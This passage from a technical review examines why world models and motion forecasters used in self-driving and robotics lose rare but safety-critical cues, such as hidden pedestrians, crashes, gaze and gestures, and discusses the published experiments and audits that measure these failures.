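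Signals that are predictable as a group aren't always kept either. In a third experiment, the A/B pair competed with a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs, each of which the film usually copied to the next position. The average copying probability was 93% in the cycle and 85% in the pair, whatever the cycle's length. Probe accuracy on the cycle's photographs fell as the cycle grew, and at 16 photographs the pair was better represented in all three runs. With the weakest regularisation, this reversal happened in only one of three runs. The larger cycles also used smaller pictures in a different layout, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the pictures were harder to read.

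According to the theory, this happens because a group too large for the budget has to be split, and each part then loses information because its partners are missing. The road users at a crowded junction might be such a group. Each pedestrian, cyclist and car reacts to several others, so a model that can represent only a few of them loses much of the benefit of representing any.

### Steering through a related feature

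If features support each other, a developer may be able to protect one by training on another. Levy and colleagues tried this with the four photographs by adding a loss that required the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct a coarse copy of C. At the highest weight on this loss, the probe read D almost as well as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. The probe read A and B less well than before. The researchers trained only one model per setting in this experiment, and in some settings a higher weight made the probe read both C and D less well.

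This could help with features that are hard to label. A glance or a shift of weight is difficult to annotate, but a pedestrian's position is easy to measure. Since posture helps to predict where the pedestrian will be next, a loss on position should also encourage the encoder to keep posture. (Levy and colleagues' own example is a loss on an object's velocity, which should strengthen its position.)

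A second method gives the predictor information directly, as extra input that it doesn't have to forecast. When the researchers supplied C this way, the main representation held more information about D, provided that the film copied C to D's position at least 75% of the time. At 60%, it held less. A became better represented and B mostly worse, which the theory can't explain because in it A and B have value only as a pair. At the highest copying probability, the main representation held less information about C.

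That last effect could cause trouble in a car. Suppose a separate detector supplies the traffic light's colour to the predictor. The encoder no longer has to record the colour for the predictor to use it, so the light may disappear from the representation. A planner that scores outcomes using only the representation, as LeWorldModel's does, would then have no record of the light.

An agent's action is also side information of this kind. Levy and colleagues infer that supplying actions should favour the features that the agent affects, and whatever helps to predict them, but they haven't tested this with real actions. Pendharkar's results cast some doubt on it, since a predictor that received the action still lost one bit that the action controlled. In driving video without recorded actions, a child stepping out helps to predict that the camera car will slow down, which gives the model a reason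 to represent the child. Supplying the driver's braking as an input weakens that reason, because the model can then forecast the slowing without representing the child.

### Consequences that the model must also represent

Under the theory, a warning is protected from being discarded only by its effects on other features that the encoder keeps. A mattress on a busy motorway makes the cars ahead swerve, so a model that represents those cars has a reason to represent the mattress. On an empty road there are no cars to swerve, so the mattress can help predict only its own position in the next frame.

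People usually reveal their intentions through a series of movements. A child looks at a ball in the road, shifts weight half a second later, and then steps off the kerb. A model that predicts a tenth of a second ahead gains little from the glance unless its representation contains something that the glance changes in that time. If the encoder drops the small movements between the glance and the step, keeping the glance no longer improves the model's predictions, even if the encoder represents the child's position perfectly.

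The effects also have to be common. Say a cyclist is waiting at the light in 1 frame in 1,000 and always obeys it. Knowing the light's colour then improves the forecast by only 0.001 bits per frame on average. As with the rare hazards discussed earlier, an ideal encoder could store the colour using few bits by recording it only in those frames, but a real one has to learn to do so from a very small improvement in its average loss.

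A low prediction error wouldn't assure a developer that a model had kept the features it needs for control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that prediction error and control success were uncorrelated in small models trained with SIGReg to move between two rooms or push a block. Missing features may not explain this, because the researchers measured the error on recorded expert movements, while the planner used the model to predict the results of actions the planner had generated.

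Levy and colleagues say they tested only the direction of each effect, and leave its size in large models trained on natural data to later work. They also didn't use any of the representations for planning. For rare hazards, the most important limitation is that the light was visible in every frame and, at a given $q$, equally useful in all of them. Nobody has tested whether a model keeps the light when the event it predicts occurs in one film out of a thousand.

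## Video world models: lost objects, missing collisions and imagined successes

A pixel-prediction model can also make these omissions. It has to produce the picture itself, so leaving out a cyclist always adds to its error, but the added error may be tiny.

Suppose the child at the kerb covers 0.1% of the image, roughly what a child 20 metres ahead takes up in the view of a typical car camera. A model leaves out the child and shows the wall behind instead, which makes the brightness of each of the child's pixels wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error, which counts all pixels equally, rises by only $0.001 \times 0.5^2 = 0.00025$. Foliage covers a third of the same image, and the model typically gets its brightness wrong by 0.1. A model with little spare capacity can lower its total error about as much by reducing that 0.1 to 0.096 as by drawing the child.

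### Road tiles, a lever and a missing ball

This problem appeared in early world models. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an image compressor to reproduce frames from a simple racing game, without any information about the reward. The agent earned its reward by driving over as many track tiles as possible, but the compressor failed to reproduce the tiles on the road. In a second game, their compressor reproduced the brick pattern on the walls, which was irrelevant to the task.

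*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance between image and reward errors in Dreamer, a widely used family of world models that learn by reconstructing frames and predicting rewards. The image error is summed over thousands of pixel values, while the reward error comes from a single number, so the reward error was about a hundred times smaller. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a lever, the default model predicted that the lever would move with the arm even when the arm failed to lift it. Multiplying the weight of the reward error by 100 corrected the prediction. Both versions learned from the same fixed set of recordings, so the mistake came from the default model's objective, not its data.

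When Ma and colleagues removed the image error and relied on the reward alone, the agent learned more slowly and its results varied more between runs.

A larger model can also recover an object that a smaller one loses. In *Drama*, Wang, Dusparic and colleagues (2024) trained a small world model (7 million parameters) on Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the model often generated frames without the ball. The agent scored 7 points on average, compared with 30 for a human player. A version with 3 million more parameters generated the ball in most frames and scored much higher.

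The small model had no such trouble with Pong, which also has a ball and paddles but no bricks. It drew the ball in most frames, and the agent matched the human score of 15. The likely explanation is that the bricks used up the capacity that the ball needed, though the researchers present this as a hypothesis. (The larger version also had a bigger memory for past frames, so its better image encoder may not deserve all the credit.)

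The contrast between the two games fits the laboratory results, where a reconstruction model with spare capacity scored perfectly on a one-bit cue that covered 6% of the frame. The same reasoning suggests that whether a model keeps a pedestrian in a street scene depends partly on what else is in view. A model could keep every pedestrian in its generated frames when tested on an otherwise empty road, and still lose some in a crowded market.

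### Reconstructing only part of the picture

One way to keep the background from taking up capacity is to stop reconstructing it. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) does this by modifying DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The model divides each frame into 64 patches and uses its previous internal state to predict how much attention to give each patch. It dims patches that get little attention before the frame reaches the encoder, and it reconstructs only the dimmed frame. A penalty on total attention pushes the model to attend to fewer patches, and an inverse-dynamics term stops it from ignoring everything.

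Islam and Huber tested both models on six simulated movement tasks, first with the usual plain backgrounds and then with a random photograph behind the agent in each frame. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Background | DreamerV3 | TaskSense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 777.3 | 708.4 |
| Random photographs | 397.0 | 490.2 |

TaskSense did better on all six tasks when the background changed. On plain backgrounds, its average was 9% lower, and its score on one task, making a two-legged figure run, was a third lower (474.0 against 723.9), so Islam and Huber are generous in describing the two models as matching there. Strangely, TaskSense scored higher on that task with the distracting photographs (531.2) than without them, so some of these differences may be noise.

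The more important result for safety is that, in a task with a running cheetah, the model attended to the legs and suppressed the torso and the background. Inverse dynamics favours whatever the agent moves, and in the laboratory it lost the obstacles in Golf for the same reason. None of the six tasks contains a hazard that moves by itself, so we can't tell from the scores whether TaskSense would keep one. If it suppressed a child at the kerb, the rest of the model could hardly recover the lost information, because the dimming happens before the encoder. Islam and Huber acknowledge that attention may settle on the wrong features when the cues that reveal the agent's actions differ from those that matter for long-term reward.

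### Objects that cover no pixels

When a child walks behind a parked van, no pixels show the child. If a model trained to predict pixels forgets the child, its prediction error doesn't increase until the child reappears. By then, a car using the model may be too close to stop.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep track of hidden objects. It used computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each, in matched sets of possible and impossible events. In an impossible video, a ball might pass through a brick in its path. A model that has learned the relevant physics should have a larger prediction error on the impossible version. The table gives the share of correct judgements, where guessing would score 50%.

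| Model | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 53.8% |
| Cosmos-4B | compressed image codes | 49.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | its own representations | 57.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

All three models scored close to chance, so neither kind of prediction solved the problem. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The low scores may also reflect limited context more than a failure to learn physics, because such models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. On an older test with simpler scenes, V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2% and VideoMAEv2 scored 59.4%.

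### Driving data in which everyone survives

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, deals with crashes, which are usually missing from the training data, unlike the tiles, the lever and the ball. Standard collections of driving video contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and drivers usually brake or steer away in time when a conflict develops. The recordings include some dangerous situations, but nearly all of them end safely. The researchers call this survivorship bias.

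Survivorship bias can be more harmful than rarity alone. A model trained on few dangerous situations might be uncertain about how they end, but training on a thousand near misses and no crashes gives it good statistical reason to predict a safe ending. The recordings also contain almost no examples of drivers who keep going without reacting to danger, so the model has little evidence for predicting what would happen if the car didn't brake, which is a prediction the planner needs.

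The researchers tested two driving models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam videos of real crashes involving the car with the camera. Each model received the path the car took and a single frame from about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the impact. It generated 25 frames, covering about four seconds. Reviewers who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a collision.

Starting half a second before the impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both rates were lower when the models started earlier.

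The other videos showed something harmless instead of the crash. Most often, the camera car departed from the path given to the model, for example by stopping. In another common pattern, the gap never closed because the other vehicle kept pace with the camera car or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining videos without a collision, the other road user changed course or faded from view. When a van crossed the road ahead, the van vanished in Vista's video, while the camera car stopped in GEM's.

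Generated videos that depart from the given path are particularly misleading for a planner. If the planner specifies that the car drives on but the model generates a video of it stopping, the planner attributes the safe result to driving on.

Pixel weighting is a poor explanation for these failures. Half a second before a crash, the other vehicle usually fills a large part of the frame, so leaving it out would add a lot to the error.

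### Retraining on real crashes

To correct the bias, the Wisconsin researchers trained what they call a neutral world model on videos of routine driving and real accidents. Crashes made up 41% of the training clips. The table compares their model with Vista and GEM.

| Share of generated videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real crashes, starting 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
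| 50 routine clips from the accident collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 routine clips from nuScenes, a standard driving collection | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The routine clips from the accident collection test whether the model simply generates a crash whenever a video looks like dashcam footage. The 8% rate is far below 86%, so the model was evidently responding to something more specific.

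The 86% may still overstate how well the model can foresee a crash from the scene alone. The frames were a sixth of a second apart, and the model received the car's path as four positions, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. In a video that starts half a second before the impact, all four positions come after it. They could reveal the crash, for instance by showing that the car stopped abruptly. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would have blurred this clue, but a model trained on thousands of crashes could have learned to use it. Vista and GEM had little chance to do so.

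The false collisions also matter more than they appear to from the table. A car that used the model to check its intended path every four seconds would make 900 checks an hour. If the model generated a false collision in 1% of them, the car would get nine false alarms an hour. A sample of 100 clips is too small to rule out a rate of 3%, which would mean 27 false alarms an hour.

### How much did the loss contribute?

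The researchers changed the training objective as well as the data. Their model first compresses each frame into a grid of 64 by 40 cells, and an ordinary loss counts errors in all the cells equally. They raised the weight of cells that contain other road users to

$$W = 1 + \bar A,$$

where $\bar A$ is close to zero outside the boxes drawn around road users, and the squares of its values over a whole clip add up to 1.

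This formula adds only a little emphasis. A clip of 25 frames has 64,000 cells, and a child who covers 0.1% of each frame fills 64 of them. If the child is the only road user and the extra weight is spread evenly, each of those cells gets an additional weight of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. The child's share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

The weighting did help in one test. The researchers specified where another road user should go and measured how closely the generated video followed. Training with the extra weight improved the match, especially for pedestrians. But they didn't measure how often the model generates a collision without the weighting, so the 86% can't be divided between the new loss and the new data. Given how small the extra weight is, the crash videos probably account for most of the improvement. (A stronger incentive would be a separate output that predicts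 risk directly, which a later section discusses.)

### Choosing between two paths

A world model can help a planner judge which of several actions is safer even if its videos are imperfect. The Wisconsin researchers selected 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a test of driving systems, in which two systems had proposed different paths: a good one that scored above 0.9 out of 1 and a bad one that scored below 0.2. The world model generated a video for each path, and the researchers used a fixed formula to choose between them based on safety, progress and comfort.

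The chosen paths scored 0.637 on average with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. These figures imply that Vista picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of the scenes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The neutral model did clearly better, at 77% to 82%. The scenes were unusually hard, because the researchers included only those where the two systems disagreed.

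A second test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six low-speed trials, the researchers pulled the dummy across the van's path while a person drove. They then gave each model frames from the recordings and had it compare driving on with braking.

| Correct choices | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 frames before the dummy began to cross (correct: drive on) | 100% | 90% |
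| 30 frames after it began to cross (correct: brake) | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model's three mistakes were all decisions to brake just before the dummy moved. Vista mostly chose to keep driving towards the dummy, and in one example the dummy stayed at a constant distance from the van in Vista's video. This test is small, but in one way it is stronger evidence than the 86%, because driving on was a hypothetical path once the driver had started braking and so couldn't reveal what really happened next.

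The neutral model can't yet guide a moving car. It takes about 23 seconds on a single graphics processor to generate each four-second video.

### Searching a model for a crash

A planner that generates only one video can easily miss a crash that appears in one out of 50. The driving models in these tests are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into video, so different noise gives a different future.

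*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such outcomes. A user describes an event, such as a collision. A separate vision-language model, which can answer questions about videos, estimates whether the generated video shows that event. STRESSDREAM adjusts the video model's starting noise in small steps to make a "yes" more likely. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because the video model tends to produce nonsense from noise unlike the noise used in its training.

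When the model had learned about the event, steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the videos from 54% to 94%. The steered videos also reflected some physical differences. Steering produced a spill when a robot handled an open bag of coffee beans, but not when the bag was closed or held sticky sweets.

Seo and colleagues then steered two versions of Vista towards collisions. The original version had no collisions in its training data, and steering failed to produce any. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than unsteered videos from the second version, which the researchers had trained further on data with collisions. This suggests that a longer search with this method would not have found a crash. Both versions were the same kind of model, so the comparison is clearer evidence than the Wisconsin experiment that the training data explains the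 failure.

A failed search doesn't prove that the model can't generate a crash, because each search took only 20 steps and the second term deliberately excludes unusual noise. If a model was trained only on safe driving, finding no crash in it is not evidence that a planned path is safe. Seo and colleagues also point out that "plausible" here means plausible to the model, which may differ from what is physically possible. Their method needs a description of the event, so it can't look for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

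### Accurate arms and inaccurate objects

Robots offer a more direct check, because researchers can give the same commands to a real robot and to a world model. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models, using 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the recordings with a human operator, about 40% of the attempts fail. Each model received the opening view and the full sequence of movements, and had to generate the rest of the video.

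In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but in the generated video it picks the fruit up. A developer using this model to evaluate a robot's control system would count the failure as a success.

Duan and colleagues also measured how closely the generated arm and the handled object followed their real paths, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores of two models on the first 30 seconds of recordings from one of the robots:

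| Model | Robot arm | Handled object |
|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 78.8 | 29.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 89.4 | 45.4 |

Every model followed the arms of both robots, and human hands, better than it followed the objects. The commands almost determine where the arm goes, so a model can draw it in the right place mostly by following them. To place the object correctly, the model has to predict what happens on contact. Dreamer's imagined lever pull was a similar mistake.

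Even the best model overall, GE-Sim 2.0, had this weakness. Over the full recordings from the same robot, it scored 73.5 for following the real paths but 60.3 for getting physical outcomes right, such as whether the gripper was holding the fruit. A vision-language model judged the outcomes. In a check, 119 people compared pairs of videos, and their preferences agreed with WorldOracle's scores 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the score.

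Not all the errors were optimistic. In one case the generated arm followed the real one closely, but the drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in the video. Duan and colleagues don't report whether failures became successes more often than the reverse, so their results don't establish an overall bias towards success.

The researchers had trained the models further on 1,779 recordings from this robot, in which around 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy. The training data therefore included failed grasps, whereas the original Vista's included no crashes, so a complete absence of failures can't explain the results for this robot. Successes were still four times as common, though, and may have made up an even higher proportion of the models' earlier training data.

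The training objective could also be a cause. Whether a gripper has caught a piece of fruit may show in only a few pixels, which add little to the total pixel error. GE-Sim 2.0 did worst at picking up fruit, and the other models also did poorly at it, while results for tasks with large cups and drawers were better on some measures. This pattern fits that explanation, but it could also arise if small objects simply require a more precise grip.

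A third possibility is that nobody could have predicted some of the outcomes. Whether a grasp succeeds can depend on differences of a few millimetres that the opening view doesn't show, particularly after a minute of earlier attempts has moved the fruit. The best forecast would then be a probability of success, but a single video has to show either a success or a failure.

Each explanation can be tested with a different experiment. Researchers could test the data explanation by doubling the share of failures in the training data while keeping the model and loss the same. They could test the objective explanation by keeping the data the same and giving the area around the gripper more weight in the loss. To test whether the outcome is really unpredictable, they could generate a hundred videos from the same opening view and commands, then check whether grasps fail about as often as when a real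 robot repeats the attempt.

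## Human intention in motion forecasting

Many self-driving systems use a narrower kind of world model, a motion forecaster. It takes the recent positions of surrounding people and vehicles, usually with a map, and predicts where they will be over the next few seconds, without generating video. The planner then excludes routes that could lead to a collision. In their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that the same past can lead to several futures. For example, a car in a lane marked for going straight or turning left may do either. They argue that a forecaster should therefore output several paths with a probability for each.

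To a forecasting model that receives only positions on a map, a child standing at the kerb is a point that hasn't moved for two seconds. The detection system has usually discarded the child's gaze, posture and gestures by then. The forecaster can therefore miss an intention because its input lacks any sign of it, or because it ignores a sign that the input does contain, such as a friend approaching from across the road.

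### Why the past path dominates the score

Researchers usually score a forecast by its average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, or by its final displacement error, the distance at the last moment. If a forecaster outputs $K$ possible paths, usually only the closest one counts:

$$\mathrm{minADE} = \min_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\hat y_t^{(k)} - y_t\big\|.$$

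This score does not depend on probabilities. If one of six predicted paths takes the child into the road, the score is the same whether the model gives that path a probability of 50% or 0.1%, although a planner should treat the two forecasts very differently. A third score, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened.

All of these scores are averages over many scenes, and in most scenes people carry on as before. If one pedestrian in 500 changes course because of somebody else, and ignoring that other person adds a metre to the error, the average error rises by 2 millimetres. Good forecasters have errors of about 30 centimetres on one standard pedestrian test, so nobody would notice the difference. Training a model to reduce such an average therefore strongly rewards continuing each path smoothly and gives almost no reward for learning why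 people stop or turn.

Relying on the past path is also risky because the tracking system can lose it, as it did before the fatal crash in Tempe described in a later section.

### Street scenes and basketball

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, made the first measurement of how much each input contributes to a forecaster's accuracy. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the $n$ inputs in a set $N$, and the payout $\nu(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The contribution of input $i$ is

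$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big).$$

The formula adds input $i$ to every possible combination of the other inputs and averages the change in accuracy, giving each size of combination the same total weight.

To apply it, the researchers left out a neighbour by cutting the neighbour's connection to the target inside the model, because replacing the neighbour's path with an average one would still leave somebody in the scene. They replaced the target's own past with one in which the target stays still. They recorded the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. As a check, they added a random person from another time or scene, who should contribute nothing.

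In recordings of pedestrians, campus traffic and city driving, the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as the random person did. The table shows a simpler test, which compares minADE with and without all the neighbours. Trajectron++ is a well-known forecaster, and Trajectron++Edge is the paper's variant with a separate connection for each neighbour. The datasets use different units, so errors are comparable only within a row.

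| Dataset | Trajectron++, with neighbours | Trajectron++, without | Trajectron++Edge, with neighbours | Trajectron++Edge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Campus traffic (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Professional basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

On basketball data, removing the other players and the ball raised the prediction error by 36% for one model and 57% for the other. The same designs can therefore learn how people react to each other when those reactions affect the prediction error often enough. Basketball players respond to one another almost constantly, while people on a pavement seldom need to.

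Makansi and colleagues concluded that the models were "unable to reason about interactions" on the standard datasets. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a neighbour who matters greatly in one scene out of 500 would also have an average contribution close to zero.

Later work suggests that the data is only part of the explanation. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) reports that giving a model rules for which pedestrians belong together cut its average error by up to 40% on ETH-UCY and SDD, compared with a version of the same capacity without those rules. Those datasets therefore contain useful information about neighbours that the 2021 models failed to extract. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also reports that including the other pedestrians reduced the average error from 1.35 to 1.02 and the final error from 2.94 to 2.03 on JTA,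 a set of computer-generated street scenes.

### Deleting road users who did not matter

A forecast can also depend on road users who have no influence on the car whose path is being predicted. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch recordings from Waymo's cars and mark every road user who influenced the car. Five people labelled each scene, and although a single vote was enough to count a road user as relevant, only 13% qualified on average. The researchers then deleted all the others and had several models forecast the car's path again. Since the deleted road users hadn't influenced the car, the forecasts should have stayed the same.

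The error in each scene changed by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model, counting both increases and decreases. The average error rose by only 2% to 8%. For one model, MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43% of the scenes.

The models still gave more weight to the relevant road users, but they were also sensitive to a large number of irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres.

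Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the models may have used parked cars to locate the road, although their input included a detailed map. After the deletions, some predicted paths broke traffic rules. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also made its forecasts more accurate. But a child waiting at a kerb is stationary too, so this training could teach a model to ignore the child.

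### Audits from 2026

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, applied Shapley values to newer forecasters. In each scene they identified the neighbours that improved the forecast, then tested the model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none. The table shows the minADE in metres.

| Model and data | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
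|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo (pairs of road users) | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

These models clearly use information about neighbouring agents, since removing all neighbours raised the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on Waymo's data. Jost and colleagues emphasise that harmful neighbours nearly cancel out the benefit of helpful ones, which fairly describes QEANet and LAformer, but for MTR and EDA the harmful neighbours added less than 1% to the error.

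The column for helpful neighbours also makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers chose those neighbours after seeing what really happened. Even if every neighbour shifted the forecast at random, some shifts would help by luck, and keeping only those would lower the error.

More worryingly, when QEANet was trained five times on the same data with different random starting points, the neighbours that helped differed between the copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random for each one. Retraining can therefore change which people a model responds to, even on the same data.

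Jost and colleagues also repeated the deletion test with the human labels. Deleting the road users labeled relevant changed the error by 62% for MTR and 73% for EDA, compared with 13% and 17% for those labeled irrelevant. But including the relevant road users improved MTR's forecast only slightly more often than chance, and often made it worse.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained four forecasters without the most crowded 15% of Waymo scenes, then tested them on those scenes with the irrelevant road users removed. Their minADE was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. But a fifth model, which never receives any neighbours or a map, also did 6% worse, so the test scenes must themselves have been harder. Its error grew by 0.31 metres, more than the 0.21 metres for Wayformer, the most accurate of the four. The percentages are therefore weak evidence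 of how much of the increase came from removing road users.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) audited SparseDrive, which plans a route directly from camera images. On average, a road user who could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as one who couldn't. But in some individual frames, an irrelevant road user shifted the plan as far as a relevant one. Suppressing these irrelevant road users changed the standard scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the scores would not have revealed the problem.

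Guo and colleagues used geometry, not human labels, to decide who was relevant. They scored each road user by

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega,$$

where $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ is how far the road user's present or extrapolated position overlaps the car's path, $\tau$ is the urgency of a possible collision and $\omega$ is a weight for the type of road user. A child standing still beside the car's path has values of $\pi$ and $\tau$ close to zero, so $\rho$ is close to zero as well, however large the weight for pedestrians. If the planner slowed down for the child, the audit could flag this as a mistake, and the accompanying repair would remove the child from the planner's input. The formula measures where people are heading, which is a poor guide to what they intend.

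### What removing an input can show

If a neighbour clearly influenced somebody's path and removing that neighbour doesn't change the forecast, the model has failed to use the information. Makansi and colleagues caution that a neighbour's small contribution to the forecast doesn't prove it had no influence in reality, because the model may never have learned to recognise that influence.

A large change is harder to interpret. A street with most of its traffic deleted may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may forecast badly just because the scene is unfamiliar. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a second model without the input, as in the experiment on computer-generated street scenes. But that shows how useful the information is to a newly trained model, not whether an existing model uses it.

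The number of road users removed matters too. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other is still in the way. Shapley values handle this case because they also measure each pedestrian's effect when the other is absent.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds and replayed the same scenes with different people removed. Removing one irrelevant neighbour had little effect on a walker's path, but removing more than two often changed it. Some of the changes in prediction that Roelofs and colleagues counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

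The labels also leave out indirect influence. In one of Rahimi and colleagues' examples, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, which forces a third to slow down. Roelofs and colleagues expected their labellers to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue, even though braking by the first car would eventually affect the last. In the simulated crowds, recent forecasters handled the removal of irrelevant people fairly well but still had trouble with indirect influence.

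Removing a neighbour from the input can show that a forecast doesn't depend on it, but not which part of the model is at fault. The encoder may have dropped the neighbour's path, or the later layers may have failed to use it. A probe could distinguish the two. Removing inputs also can't test how a model handles a sign that was never in the input, such as a glance.

### Where people look before they move

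*Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) measured how much gaze data improves a forecast of pedestrian movement. Fifty-one people wearing eye-tracking virtual-reality headsets walked across a simulated shopping street while one or two automated shuttles approached, producing 537 usable crossings. A small network predicted each person's next two seconds of movement from the previous two. The basic version used the person's past motion and distance from the shuttles.

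| Information added | Average final error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.90 cm | – |
| Head direction | 23.19 cm | −3.0% |
| Gaze direction | 22.95 cm | −4.0% |
| Situation | 22.66 cm | −5.2% |
| Gaze direction and situation | 21.88 cm | −8.5% |

The situation consisted of the shuttle's approach angle, whether it gave way, whether it displayed a signal and how many shuttles there were. The benefit of using both the situation and gaze was nearly the sum of their separate benefits, which suggests that they provide different information.

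Gaze improved only the longer-range predictions. Half a second ahead, the error was 0.27 centimetres without gaze and 0.29 with it. Two seconds ahead, gaze reduced the error by almost a centimetre. This fits the earlier argument that training a model to predict a very short time ahead does little to make it retain information about where a person glances.

Gaze improved the forecast most, by 5.4%, when the shuttle approached from behind and to one side, so that people had to turn to see it. When its path crossed theirs at a right angle, the gain was only 2.7%. The best measure of gaze did slightly better than the best measure of head direction, but Li and colleagues don't consider this difference conclusive after correcting for the number of comparisons. Head direction is much easier for a car's camera to estimate. The precise direction of gaze was more useful than labels such as "looking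 at a shuttle", most of which made the forecast slightly worse.

The one-centimetre gain is an average that includes a lot of uneventful walking, so gaze could matter much more for safety in the few moments when somebody hesitates. In some of Li and colleagues' examples, gaze helped the model anticipate hesitation. In others, when a person suddenly changed direction, the model given gaze and the situation did worse than the basic one.

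Everyone in the experiment had instructions to cross, so their gaze could help predict when and how they would cross, but not whether they would cross at all, which is what a driver needs to know about a child at the kerb.

### Reading gestures

*Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites research in which almost 90% of pedestrians turned their head or eyes before crossing but fewer than 2% made an explicit gesture. Ordinary driving data therefore gives a model few examples of gestures to learn from. But when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the gesture overrides the light.

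Vision-language models might fill this gap, because they learn from far more than driving data. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three such models on acted commands such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that combines missed gestures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while descriptions by licensed drivers scored 0.70. The test used only eight short videos of one actor against a white wall.

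*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used dashcam footage of real streets instead. In only 23 of the 346 clips did a pedestrian gesture at the car. Given still frames, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 21 of the 23 clips with gestures and 26 of 46 clips without them. Most of the gestures it missed were quick and small, such as a hand raised at waist height. One was a nod that a researcher couldn't see even after watching the clip several times.

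These tests used models from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The information needed to recognize gestures does seem to be in the video. Mahdi and colleagues extracted the positions of people's joints from video and trained a simple classifier to distinguish "stop", "go", a greeting and no gesture, which it did correctly 87% of the time. But each of the 180 clips showed a single pedestrian, and they had cut out the frames in which nobody was gesturing. A car would first have to pick out the relevant person and detect when they were gesturing.

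A forecaster could learn what a gesture means from what traffic does next, by the same argument as for an unpredictable traffic light. But gestures would have to be in its input and common enough to affect the average error.

### The copycat problem

A driving policy, a network that chooses the car's next actions directly, can rely on the car's past motion just as a forecaster relies on a pedestrian's. Most policies learn by imitating recordings of human drivers.

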